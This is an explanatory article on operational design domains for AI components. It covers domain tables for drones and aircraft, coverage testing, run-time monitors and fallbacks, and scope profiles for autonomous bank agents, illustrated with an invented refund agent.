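# Operational design domains for AI components: stating what a component is for, detecting when it is outside, and handing over to a fallback

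## What an operational design domain is, and the parts of a system built around one

An operational design domain (ODD, or "domain") is a written statement of the conditions in which an automated system is meant to work. The domain of a driverless shuttle, for example, might be a single university campus, in daylight and dry weather, at low speed. Outside those conditions, the shuttle's makers don't promise that it will work, and a human driver, a simpler controller, or a routine that parks the vehicle has to take over. The idea comes from automated driving. It has since spread to ships, railways and aircraft (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*). More recently, researchers have proposed it for AI agents, which are models that use tools to take actions over several steps.

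The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its document J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. In one example, a truck collects parts at a seaport and delivers them to a distribution center 30 miles away, and its ODD is daytime operation inside the port and on the specific roads of that route. A feature has only one ODD, which can include many variables, and the feature works as designed only while every variable meets its criterion. For example, a feature designed for fair weather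 and daylight is outside its ODD in rain at noon or on a clear night.

Automated driving needed operational design domains because nobody can test a car everywhere. Hawkins explains in *Defining the operating environment* that a road vehicle has to be safe in all conditions, but its makers can demonstrate safe autonomous operation only in some of them. Cameras may work poorly in bright, low-angle sunlight, and water or ice changes the stopping distance, so a thousand uneventful hours on dry roads are weak evidence of safety on wet ones. Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, extend the point to computing systems in general, where testing provides assurance only for the parts of the domain it covers. Test results can also become outdated. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists ordinary changes, such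 as database migrations and new data formats, that can make an agent less reliable after testing without anyone noticing.

A narrow domain can make a hard problem easy. Airport people movers have run without drivers for decades because physical barriers keep everything else off their path. But engineers also use the domain to choose test environments and check the coverage of their data, so if the domain statement omits a condition, their safety work may miss it too. Hawkins notes that no published catalog of conditions guarantees completeness.

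Two invented systems illustrate the idea. The first is a drone that inspects rooftops. Its camera-based detector is a neural network that finds people in the images so that the drone does not land near them. The detector's domain might be daylight, no rain or fog, and a height of 10 to 60 meters. The second is a bank's refund agent, a language model that reads a customer's message, looks up the account and pays refunds. Its domain might cover duplicate card charges and overdraft fees, on personal accounts, up to $200. Much of an agent's domain is a scope statement, an explicit rule about which requests, targets or actions the agent may handle.

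### The four parts of the design

Hawkins asks developers to show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A written domain alone cannot meet these demands, so the system also needs a monitor, a handover and a fallback, in that order.

Without a written domain, the other parts of the system have no defined boundary to act on. If the bank never wrote down which accounts its refund agent may handle, the agent will treat a business account like any other, and nobody will have a basis for calling the result an error.

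The monitor checks, while the system runs, whether a domain exit has happened or is near. A domain exit occurs when conditions, a request or an action fall outside the stated domain. Without a monitor, the component keeps running after a domain exit. A monitor matters more for neural networks than for most machinery, because a network typically returns an answer to any input of the right format. For example, the drone's detector may report an empty roof at night in the same form as it does at noon. A monitor can make two kinds of error. A miss is a domain exit that it fails to detect, and a false alarm is a case that it flags even though the case is inside the domain.

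The handover is the transfer of control from the AI component to the fallback, and it takes time. A car that asks its user to take over must keep driving for at least several seconds while the user gets ready. If the designers have not planned this step, a correct alarm can leave a moving vehicle with nobody driving it. There is a separate theory of when such a switch is safe.

The fallback is whatever takes over: a simpler controller, another model, a person or a safe stop. Without one, an alarm doesn't change what the system does. SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate functions, and a system that can do one may not be able to do the other. According to a note in the 2021 edition, which appears in iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, an automated system may operate temporarily outside its domain while it performs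 the fallback. So the fallback has to work in the conditions that the component's domain excludes. For example, if fog stops the drone's detector from working, an escape routine that steers by the same camera can't serve as the fallback.

In run-time assurance, a trusted monitor and a trusted fallback keep an untrusted component within safe limits. This is attractive for AI because the safety argument can then rest mainly on the monitor and fallback, which may be much simpler than the model.

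Many fallbacks end in a minimal risk condition, which the 2021 version of the driving standard, as given by iTeh Standards, defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car may stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or drive itself back to a depot, depending on what has failed and where. Some risk remains, since another driver can still hit a car that has stopped in traffic. Not every fallback ends this way. When a traffic-jam feature encounters a crash scene and prompts the user to take over, the user may steer around the wreck and drive on.

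The minimal risk condition has to be adapted for systems other than road vehicles. A drone in mid-air cannot park, and hovering uses up its battery. For the refund agent, the nearest equivalent is a case on hold with no money moved, but if the agent halts between paying a refund and recording it, the accounts are in a worse state than if it had finished the task or never started. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference model for information systems that include agents, accordingly gives the role of the minimal risk condition to rollback, which returns the system to an earlier stable state.

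### Who supplies the fallback

SAE levels 2, 3 and 4 divide these jobs differently between person and machine. At level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and supervises the system, so the driver is both monitor and fallback. At level 3 the system performs the whole driving task within its domain, detects when it is about to leave that domain, and asks a person to take over. This person, the "fallback-ready user", need not supervise but must be able to respond. At level 4 the system also performs the fallback, reaching a minimal risk condition without anyone's help.

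Levels 3 and 4 can therefore involve equal driving skill, but a level 4 system never depends on a person to respond. A level 3 feature that can park itself when there is a clear shoulder is still level 3, because it cannot guarantee a safe stop in every case. The main change that SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) reports is a clarification of this distinction, which readers evidently found hard to understand.

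Proposals for AI agents follow the scheme closely. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) adapts the driving levels into tiers for bank agents and defines each tier by what the agent does and who or what provides the fallback.

| SAE level | Who detects a domain exit | Who supplies the fallback | Corresponding agent tier in Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
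| 2 | The driver | The driver, continuously | T2: a loan agent gathers data and fills in an application, but a person approves each write to the bank's systems |
| 3 | The system | A person, on request | T3: a trade-surveillance agent closes low-scoring alerts and escalates unknown patterns |
| 4 | The system | The system | T4: a fraud model approves or declines card payments within milliseconds, under pre-set rules |

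They write that in the T3 tier "the handoff is where the risk resides". Their T4 tier is looser than the SAE International level 4 it is modelled on. A T4 agent must fall back to a defined and tested safe state "to the extent possible", whereas SAE requires this capability at level 4, with an exception only for rare catastrophes that disable the system. They also argue that an agent can do far more kinds of things than a vehicle that carries passengers between two points, so they specify the permitted classes of action and the surrounding controls as well as the tier and the domain. Tan (2026), in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, draws on the same precedent for software that an AI rewrites by itself, and requires both a detector that triggers escalation and a verified fallback.

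These schemes inherit only a description of roles. SAE International states that a manufacturer assigns a level according to design intent, and that no complete set of tests could verify it. The user of a level 3 car who has fallen asleep is still, by definition, the fallback-ready user. A system can therefore have a designated fallback that doesn't work in practice, as when a bank employee approves an agent's requests without reading them.

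### The domain of the system and the domain of the component

An AI component is one trained model, or one agent built on a model, inside a larger system. It needs its own domain. Carmakers use "ODD" for the domain of the whole vehicle or feature, as Werner and colleagues point out. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "ODD" for the AI component and calls the conditions of the whole system its "operational domain". The terms "system domain" and "component domain" avoid this ambiguity. In EASA's scheme, the component domain describes the system's conditions in more detail, because engineers use it to select training data and to monitor incoming data during operation.

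Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, work through a case with numbers. An aircraft has a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which it must operate properly. Its designers give a machine-learning component the takeoff portion: speeds from 0 to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. They then find too little takeoff data from below sea level to train on, and so they restrict the model inside the component to altitudes of zero and up. The two domains now differ by a strip:

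- component: 0 ≤ Mach ≤ 0.4 and −1,300 ft ≤ altitude ≤ 15,000 ft
- model: 0 ≤ Mach ≤ 0.4 and 0 ft ≤ altitude ≤ 15,000 ft

A takeoff from an airfield 500 feet below sea level is normal for the aircraft but outside the model's domain. The software around the model has to recognize the case and handle it another way. A model's domain is often narrower than the system's, but designers sometimes make it larger for robustness.

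A component leaving its domain is therefore often a routine event for the system. The drone may be able to fly through fog as long as it does not try to land, in which case the system should forbid landing when the detector leaves its domain but need not end the flight. Similarly, a customer's $900 claim is outside the refund agent's domain, but the bank can still handle it.

### Training data, ability and purpose

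The domain is different from the training distribution, the range of data from which a model learned, though people often confuse the two. Kaakai and colleagues divide the data inside a model's domain into the samples used in training and those the model has never seen, on which it must still perform. The drone's detector, for example, must work on roofs that appear in none of its training images. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the training data, whether or not the written domain excludes it. A roof covered in solar panels might be out of distribution for the detector but still inside its domain. Kaakai and colleagues also identify "novelty" data, which fall inside the domain as written but would fall outside it if its writers had thought of one more parameter. For example, if nobody listed snow on the ground as a parameter, a roof white with snow in clear daylight would pass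 every check against the written domain.

Nor is the domain a measure of what the model can do. Here usage differs between authors. Weyns and Andersson define the ODD of a system S as a set of working points:

ODD(S) = {(u, c) : (u, c) satisfies R, B and C}

In this formula, c is a context, u is the system's usefulness in that context, and R, B and C are the requirements, constraints and contexts of the design. On their account, all software has such a domain, even if nobody has written it down. They concede that the edge of the domain is hard to find for learned components, because a trained network also makes predictions beyond its training set and nobody can fully guarantee their precision. The narrower sense, a stated domain, is more useful for safety work because it allows for a component that fails inside its domain or succeeds well outside it. This mismatch is widest for a general-purpose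 model, which is built for many kinds of task, most of them not listed in advance. The model behind the refund agent could probably draft a mortgage complaint or write a poem, but that doesn't put those tasks in its domain.

The domain also differs from the maker's "intended purpose". The purpose is what a product is for, while the domain is the conditions under which it should work. In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA distinguishes the two by asking for evidence that a system performs its intended function within its declared operational domain. Two detectors can both be meant to keep drones away from people, even if one is designed for daylight and the other, with a thermal camera, for darkness. Purposes also tend to be too broad for a monitor to check. "Helping customers whom the bank has wrongly charged" covers a $5,000 refund to a company, which only the written limits rule out.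 But the refund agent's purpose and domain partly overlap, because the customer's request is itself one of the operating conditions. Whoever writes the agent's scope statement has to turn its purpose into limits that software can test.

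## How the domain of a perception or control component is written down

Engineers often write the domain of a perception or control component as a table. Each row names a condition, such as altitude or rainfall, and gives the limits within which the component should work. Published tables and the standards they follow show how much engineers can state before a system enters service, but only tests can provide evidence that a component works within its limits.

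### The standard attribute groups

ISO 34503, a 2023 international standard for automated road vehicles, sorts operating conditions into three groups. Scenery is whatever stays in place, such as roads and buildings. The environment includes the weather and conditions such as the satellite signal a vehicle needs for positioning. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

In the table format that Werner and colleagues adapted for aviation, each row is marked "include" or "exclude". An included row means that the system works under that condition in every combination with the other included rows. An excluded row means that operators must not use the system in that condition, or must switch it off. If no row mentions a condition, readers assume that it doesn't affect the system, and the engineers have to check that assumption.

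The rail industry has its own specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004 (2025). *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) describes it from the point of view of the train maker Alstom. The specification lists ten purposes for a domain, including working out which sensors a system needs to detect that it has left the domain. The paper also gives a very small example from another industry, a model that looks for defects in photographs of welds. Its domain limits three properties of the photograph, rather than conditions in the factory: brightness, rotation (between −30 and +30 degrees) and the shift of the part within the image (up to 5 millimeters).

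### From the aircraft to the component

For a more complex product, engineers have to work down from the whole machine to the data that the model receives. EASA's *Concept Paper* (second issue, March 2024) describes how to do this in aviation. Engineers first write a concept of operations, which describes who uses the system, for which tasks and in what scenarios, and derive the system domain from it. They then break the system into functions and mark the ones that use machine learning. Next, they write a domain for each learned component and trace its parameters back to the system domain where they can. Some parameters, such as a camera's contrast or the blur that vibration causes, have no counterpart there. Experts then review the parameters, their ranges and how one range depends on another.

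EASA supplies objectives but few methods. It expects the choice of parameters to come from industry standards, and the main candidate, ED-324/ARP6983, does not appear to be finished as of late 2026. EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, is developing it with SAE International. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) explains that the first issue covers only models that learn from labeled examples and do not change in service. The first issue also excludes aviation's two most critical assurance levels, and EASA will not accept learned components at those levels at first either. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still lists the standard as under development. EUROCAE's *WG 114* page gives June 2027 as the target date for a companion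 document of supporting information.

The regulation is also unfinished. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. The first was still a proposal in September 2026, when EASA (2026) described its work to Asian and Pacific regulators. A third issue of the *Concept Paper* was open for comment until August 12, and according to EASA (2026) it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that act with no human present. The worked specifications that exist so far therefore come mostly from researchers, who had to interpret guidance that may still change.

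### A worked specification: pyCASX

Werner and colleagues, most of them at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), followed EASA's route for pyCASX, an experimental system that warns pilots of a likely mid-air collision and advises them how to avoid it. Systems in this family look up advice in precalculated data that is hard to fit on certified aircraft computers, so pyCASX uses neural networks to compress it. The system domain has 37 rows. It includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and climb or descent rates up to 5,000 feet per minute, and excludes adverse weather, terrain and structures.

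One of the learned components gives only vertical advice, and its domain has 16 rows. The table replaces absolute altitude with the difference in height between two aircraft, because the network needs only the difference. The new row allows up to 10,000 feet either way. This figure follows from the other limits, because the network's look-ahead time is at most 60 seconds, and two aircraft approaching each other vertically at 5,000 feet per minute each will close a gap of 10,000 feet in that time.

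The component's table has two extra columns, for each parameter's source, such as a GPS receiver, and its statistical distribution. EASA requires the distribution because a model's test results carry over to service only if the data in service resemble the test data. The DLR team could fill in the distribution column only for constants, because it had not yet collected the data needed for the other parameters. Some of the constants are also idealized. Following earlier research, the table sets the pilot's reaction time to zero seconds, which, read literally, excludes every human pilot from the domain.

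The domain for pyCASX's horizontal-advice component has 16 parameters, including all six from an earlier domain that the MLEAP research project wrote for the same kind of system. The shorter list omits aircraft type, so helicopters could enter the training data, and a monitor built from the list would not check for them. Two expert teams wrote very different domains for much the same task. Werner and colleagues check the longer list against expert opinion, existing standards and further data, but none of these can prove that the list is complete.

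### Describing a domain by its data

Engineers can't tell from limits alone which data to collect, or what can go wrong near the boundary. Kaakai and colleagues, whose approach feeds into ED-324, therefore describe a domain through the data that a component may meet. They record a range for each parameter and, where it matters, a distribution. The parameters cover the environment, the aircraft's own motion and the health of the system, such as whether the component must cope with a failed sensor. They then sort data points by their position relative to the domain. The examples below come from the takeoff model described earlier, whose limits are Mach 0.4, sea level and 15,000 feet.

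| Kind of data | Definition | Takeoff example | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge case | One parameter is at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level | Watch for extreme values |
| Corner case | Several parameters are at their limits together | Mach 0.4 at sea level | Watch for extreme values |
| Outlier | The point is outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet | Detect it and switch to another function |
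| Inlier | A data error has moved an outside point inside | The same point, recorded as 2,000 feet | Cross-check with an independent input |
| Novelty | The point is inside only because the domain lacks a parameter | A Mach number that warm air has lowered | Find the missing parameter during design |

Some combinations of in-range values fall outside the domain. An aircraft at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet is within both the speed and altitude ranges, but no runway is that high, so Kaakai and colleagues treat the point as an outlier.

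A monitor that compares inputs with the written limits can catch the outliers in this table, but it will miss inliers and novelties such as the snow-covered roof. Kaakai and colleagues argue that if a monitor could detect novelties, engineers would already have made the relevant feature a parameter. An impossible output sometimes reveals a novelty, but otherwise the defense is careful work at design time. Limits can also prove wrong in service. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so either the designers meant to exclude them or the domain needs a higher limit.

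### A table for the drone's detector

The rooftop drone's detector can serve as a small example in the same format. All the numbers are invented.

| Group | Qualifier | Attribute | Limits | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Include | Roof pitch | 0 to 35 | degrees | Building survey |
| Environment | Include | Illuminance | 1,000 to 100,000 | lux | Light sensor |
| Environment | Include | Sun above horizon | 15 to 65 | degrees | Clock and position |
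| Environment | Include | Wind speed | 0 to 8 | m/s | Weather service |
| Environment | Exclude | Rain or fog | Any | – | Weather service |
| Dynamic elements | Include | Height above roof | 10 to 60 | m | Laser altimeter |
| Dynamic elements | Include | Drone speed | 0 to 5 | m/s | GPS |
| Dynamic elements | Include | People in view | 0 to 9 | people | None in flight |
| Operating parameters | Include | Motion blur | 0 to 3 | pixels | Image analysis |

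Software can read such a table, so engineers can generate a run-time monitor from most of it. The row for people is an exception. Someone can count the people in each image during data collection, but in flight only the detector could do so, and the monitor is supposed to check the detector.

The drone's height affects its detector by changing how large a person appears in the image. If the image is 4,000 pixels wide and spans 60 degrees, a person half a meter across the shoulders is about 170 pixels wide from a height of 10 meters but only about 29 from 60 meters. The engineers need training images across this range of sizes, and a camera with half the resolution would require a new table or a lower maximum height.

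The table also can't make the limit on one condition depend on the value of another. In dim light the camera needs a longer exposure, which blurs the image when the drone moves, so the engineers may want to allow 5 meters per second at noon but only 2 near dusk. A table of ranges can only allow 5 meters per second in all light or forbid it in all light. Werner and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own format, which also can't describe conditions that unfold over time.

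### Covering the combinations

The drone's table has eight included attributes. If the engineers divide each range into five bands, they get 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. Testing them all at one a minute would take about nine months, and a ninth attribute would make that five times longer. The engineers could instead test every pair of bands from two different attributes, and there are only 700 of these pairs. But they could then miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a low sun, a steep roof and a fast drone.

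Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a way to reduce the number of combinations before testing. Engineers first merge related parameters and work out how the rest depend on one another. They then remove combinations that are physically impossible or harmless, and finally divide the ranges into bands. Coverage is sufficient when at least one test falls into every remaining combination. In the drone's case, a low sun cannot produce the brightest light, and ruling out each such pair of bands removes 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations.

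The DLR team tried the method on VerticalCAS, a close relative of the vertical component of pyCASX. Its five variables give 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations. The team fixed the other aircraft's climb rate and ignored the previous advisory, which left 192,000. It then used the physics of the encounter. If the other aircraft flies level, a collision is possible only when the pilot's own aircraft can close the gap in height in the time left, τ. The largest gap that matters is therefore

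h_max(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 3,200 ft/min × τ)

where 100 feet is the separation that counts as a near collision and 1,500 feet is the edge of the domain. With 10 seconds left, for example, only gaps of up to about 630 feet matter. After the team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart, 76,416 combinations remained.

The 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations covered just 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62%, which shows how little of a domain a large dataset can cover. The figure isn't evidence against VerticalCAS, because nobody had designed those simulations for coverage. The method also lists the untested combinations, which engineers can turn into new tests.

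Most of the reduction, however, came from the first step, which cut the number of combinations by 99.7%. That step was a choice of scope that left out every encounter in which the other aircraft climbs or descends. So the claim that the method keeps all safety-relevant combinations holds, at best, for aircraft in level flight. Stefani and colleagues caution that testing a combination once doesn't show that the system behaves correctly there.

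Even full coverage would not show how often a component fails in use, because tests spread evenly over the combinations of conditions don't match how often each combination occurs in service. Wiesbrock (2026) illustrates this in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* with a classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one with the opposite mix measures 86%. In Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats, the true accuracy is 90.7%.

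Wiesbrock's remedy is to attach probabilities to the domain. Engineers state how common each value of a condition is and add simple functions for dependencies between conditions, such as warmer weather in summer. An algorithm completes these into a joint distribution, and the engineers draw tests from it at random. The tests then estimate how often the system fails in use instead of covering every combination, so the number needed no longer depends on the size of the domain. By the standard formula, 2,995 random tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

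Rare combinations mostly go untested, however. A combination that occurs in 1 of 100,000 cases has only a 3% chance of appearing among those 2,995 tests. Very low failure rates are also impractical to demonstrate. The least demanding of the four rail safety levels that Lefebvre Renard and colleagues list allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and demonstrating that in the same way would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure. This is another reason to base part of the safety argument on a monitor and a fallback.

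Random tests are also only as good as the distribution behind them. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, recommend taking it from real-world data if possible, then from simulation, then from a physical assumption, and only then from expert judgment. To compare a dataset with this target they use the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

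D = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

where P(x) is the share of cases that should fall into band x and Q(x) is the share that does. A perfect match gives zero. Suppose the drone should spend equal time in its five height bands, but 60% of the test images come from the lowest band and 10% from each of the others. D is then about 0.33 (with natural logarithms), which Stefani and colleagues would rate "poor". These ratings are their own proposal, since EASA sets no thresholds. They also check each parameter separately, so a dataset could pass even if all its dim images came from low flights. For this reason they follow the check with a separate test of combinations.

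### When nobody can write the limits in advance

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that engineers usually turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operational domain and a model can learn from examples instead. If so, any table of limits will be incomplete for the components that most need one.

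The objection is weaker for the external conditions of use than for the task itself. The drone needs a neural network because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make up a person, but its engineers can still write down limits for height, light and wind. Conditions that matter only to the network are harder to specify. Werner and colleagues concede that developers often can't tell which features of the data a deep network relies on, and so can't be sure which ones belong in the table.

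One reply from engineers is to derive the domain from data after collecting it. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, accept that the links between parameters are often "almost impossible to define beforehand", for example when they depend on the weather. They start from recorded conditions that count as inside the domain. Each recorded point i gives any new condition x a closeness score αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, which falls with distance, and the scores combine as

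α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

For instance, two recorded points with scores of 0.5 and 0.6 give a total of 0.8. The new condition is inside the domain if the total reaches a threshold. Engineers set this threshold using held-back data. If a condition known to be outside scores too high, the method shrinks the reach of the points near it. The resulting domain can express conditional limits, which a table cannot. For example, if the drone's records contain fast flights only in bright light, a fast flight at dusk falls outside the domain.

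Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic benchmarks and one real aviation case. It addresses only part of the objection, because someone must still decide which recorded conditions count as inside the domain, and the method can't account for a parameter that nobody recorded, such as snow on the roof. Werner and colleagues found it unclear whether EASA would accept a component domain derived from data instead of from the system's requirements. The method also needs continuous measurements, such as height or illuminance, and a customer's message to the refund agent doesn't come in that form.

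## How the domain of a language model or agent is written down

The domain of a language model or agent needs different rows from the drone's table, because a customer's message has no altitude or brightness. For the refund agent, the rows might cover the kind of request, the type of account and the actions the agent may take. Actions matter more here than for the drone's detector because the agent can change a bank balance, while the detector only reports what it finds. According to Hsu and colleagues, no published standard specifies how to state what a deployed agent may do. The schemes below are proposals, and there is little evidence yet that anyone uses them.

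### Khlaaf's taxonomy and the hazard table

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the operational design domain from driving to AI systems in general, including models such as GPT-3. Her reason was that nobody can assess the risks of a general model across all its possible applications. Her taxonomy replaces driving conditions such as roads and weather with five categories.

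| Category | What it covers | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, such as health or law | Finance |
| Users | Everyone with a role, from end users to the people who label training data | Customers, bank staff |
| Vector | The part of the system where a hazard arises, such as training data or an interface | Customer messages |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as race, age or language | Language |
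| Assets | What an organization could lose, such as data or computing power | Money |

The categories then become columns in a hazard table. Assessors choose an application, work through combinations of the other four categories, and add a row for each hazard they find. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the training data for a skin-cancer classifier under-represents part of the population, and the hazard appears when someone uses the classifier on non-white skin. The row lists human health, end user, training data, race and data, and gives a missed cancer as a possible effect. She rates this hazard 2B, where the number is severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and the letter is frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Developers add safeguards, rate the hazard again, and repeat until no unacceptable risk remains.

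A hazard row can lead to a limit on the domain. For example, the refund agent might misread a complaint in Spanish and refuse a valid refund. The bank could respond by restricting the agent to messages in English and sending all other messages to a Spanish-speaking employee.

The taxonomy sets no such limits, however. It helps people search for hazards, but a monitor can't use the word "finance" to check whether a payment is allowed. The search is also large, since the main entries in the last four categories give more than 5,000 combinations for a single application. Khlaaf does not specify how to estimate a hazard's likelihood, so the letter in each rating is a matter of judgment. She illustrates the method with three rows, each from a different system, and does not report a full assessment of any system.

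### The Agent Reliability Profile

The Agent Reliability Profile, which Hsu and colleagues proposed in September 2026, comes closer to a set of limits that software can check. Each profile describes one institution's deployment of a particular model version, including its tools, credentials, settings and owner. The same model poses a different risk if it can pay money out as well as read accounts. In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024), Mock, Schmidt and colleagues also assess the application, because they consider it "practically impossible" to write a domain for the underlying model.

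The scope of a deployment D has five elements:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier, O is the operational design domain, A⁺ and A⁻ are the sets of permitted and prohibited actions, and C is the set of controls around the agent. The institution claims that the agent works reliably within this scope and makes no claim about its reliability outside it. Tests can refute each part of the claim. The claim about the domain fails if the agent keeps operating after leaving the domain, and the claim about actions fails if the agent's credentials allow an action outside A⁺, even if the agent never takes it.

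The scale has five tiers, and T2 to T4 match driving levels 2 to 4. A T0 agent can only read or suggest, and a person does the work, so it needs no fallback. At T1, a person starts every action and is the fallback throughout. A deployment gets the label U, for "unprofiled", if nobody has specified its limits or its fallback. The institution must then fix it, suspend it or formally accept the risk.

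Hsu and colleagues classify a bank's agent as T3 rather than T2 if the logs show that employees approve everything reflexively. T2 requires a person to approve each material action, and adding an approval button isn't enough to meet that requirement. They suggest testing the employees by inserting wrong but harmless proposals and counting how many the employees catch. They also argue that a well-designed T4 agent, which supplies its own fallback, may be safer than a T3 agent whose human fallback is unreliable.

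O covers the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the cost of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate use cases in finance, including dispute resolution and margin calls, but each institution has to specify the details for its own agents.

The twelve proposed classes of action are ordered mainly by how hard an action is to undo. The last column of this table shows how they apply to the refund agent.

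| Class | Action | Can the bank undo it? | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Read or retrieve | Nothing to undo | Permitted, for this customer's account |
| A2 | Analyze or compute | Nothing to undo | Permitted |
| A3 | Draft for a person | Fully | Permitted |
| A4 | Recommend or route | Fully | Permitted |
| A5 | Write internal records | Yes | Permitted, for case notes |
| A6 | Submit or commit internally | Partly | Permitted, to close a paid case |
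| A7 | Communicate externally | With difficulty | Permitted, to reply to this customer |
| A8 | Transact within bounds, such as blocking a card | Partly | Prohibited |
| A9 | Move funds | No | Permitted, for refunds up to $200 |
| A10 | File with a regulator | No, and it has legal effect | Prohibited |
| A11 | Change access or infrastructure | No, and it adds risk | Prohibited |
| A12 | Delegate or create agents | It multiplies what the agent can do | Prohibited |

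On this scale, an agent that reads accounts without supervision is less risky than one that drafts wire transfers for one-click approval, although very sensitive data can change that. The classes are so coarse that A9 includes both a $20 refund and a $20 million transfer, so the refund agent also needs a limit on the amount. Some actions are also hard to classify. A refund might belong in A8 if the bank can cancel it for a few hours, but the customer may spend the money immediately, so A9 is the safer choice.

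Hsu and colleagues list 55 controls, including limits on amounts, such as spending caps, and a tested kill switch. They leave the institution and its regulators to choose which to use. They also add "floors", which are pass-or-fail conditions. If an agent fails one, the institution can't issue the profile, however well the agent performs on average.

The evidence behind a profile comes in three levels. At Level 1 the institution compiles the profile from its own documents and settings, at Level 2 it tests the agent itself, and at Level 3 an independent assessor runs the tests. The weakest part of the scope determines the overall level. Even Level 1 can expose a problem, such as a policy that specifies read-only access when the agent's credentials also allow it to write.

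A profile expires after a stated period, which is one month in both of the paper's worked examples. Some changes normally void it sooner:

- a new use case, or a new class of action with graver consequences
- the removal of a critical control
- a new owner
- new paths for delegating work between agents
- a change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter the behavior that the institution tested

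The last item could be expensive, since a bank that updates its model every two weeks might have to retest the agent each time. Hsu and colleagues say it is an open question which changes need a full retest and which need only a partial one.

The profile is still a working draft with two illustrative examples, and Hsu and colleagues say the next step is to compile profiles for real deployments. The draft has some institutional backing from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that builds AI benchmarks. MLCommons (2025) brought together 34 organizations to discuss what evaluations a company would need before launching an agent that can place orders or issue refunds. MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to the international Financial Stability Board, argues that "agents need to be scoped to be measured" and mentions that several banks belong to its working group.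 This shows that banks are interested, but not that any of them uses the profile. US bank regulators' guidance on model risk doesn't require anything similar, and since April 2026 it has explicitly excluded AI agents.

*Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) similarly proposes specifying an agent by the context it works in, the tools it acts through and the step that verifies and approves its results.

### A profile for the refund agent

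The following profile uses the fields that Hsu and colleagues require. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment | Refund agent, release 3, on one named model version, with tools for account lookup, payment, case notes and messages |
| Owner and issuer | Head of card services, who signs the profile |
| Autonomy tier | T3: the agent handles whole refunds, and staff take over on request |
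| Domain | Duplicate card charges and overdraft fees from the past 60 days, on personal accounts in the US, in English, for customers who have logged in |
| Permitted actions | A1 to A7 and A9, within the limits given above |
| Prohibited actions | A8 and A10 to A12 |
| Controls | The payment tool pays at most $200 per customer in 30 days, and only to the account that bore the charge. The bank logs every tool call, and staff can stop the agent mid-task |
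| Floors | The agent attempts no prohibited action and hands over at least 99% of test requests from outside the domain |
| Evidence and results | Level 1, so no test results yet |
| Source of each entry | Payment limits from the live settings, domain from a signed policy, staffing from the owner's statement |
| Evidence files | Fingerprints (hashes) of the policy and the settings files |
| Out of scope | Business accounts, suspected fraud, foreign-currency charges, loans |
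| Validity | One month, or until the model, tools, domain, controls or owner change |
| Open issues | Nobody has tested whether the agent recognizes suspected fraud |

The limit applies to the customer's total over 30 days because a limit on each payment would be easy to evade. A customer could split a $900 claim into five claims of $180.

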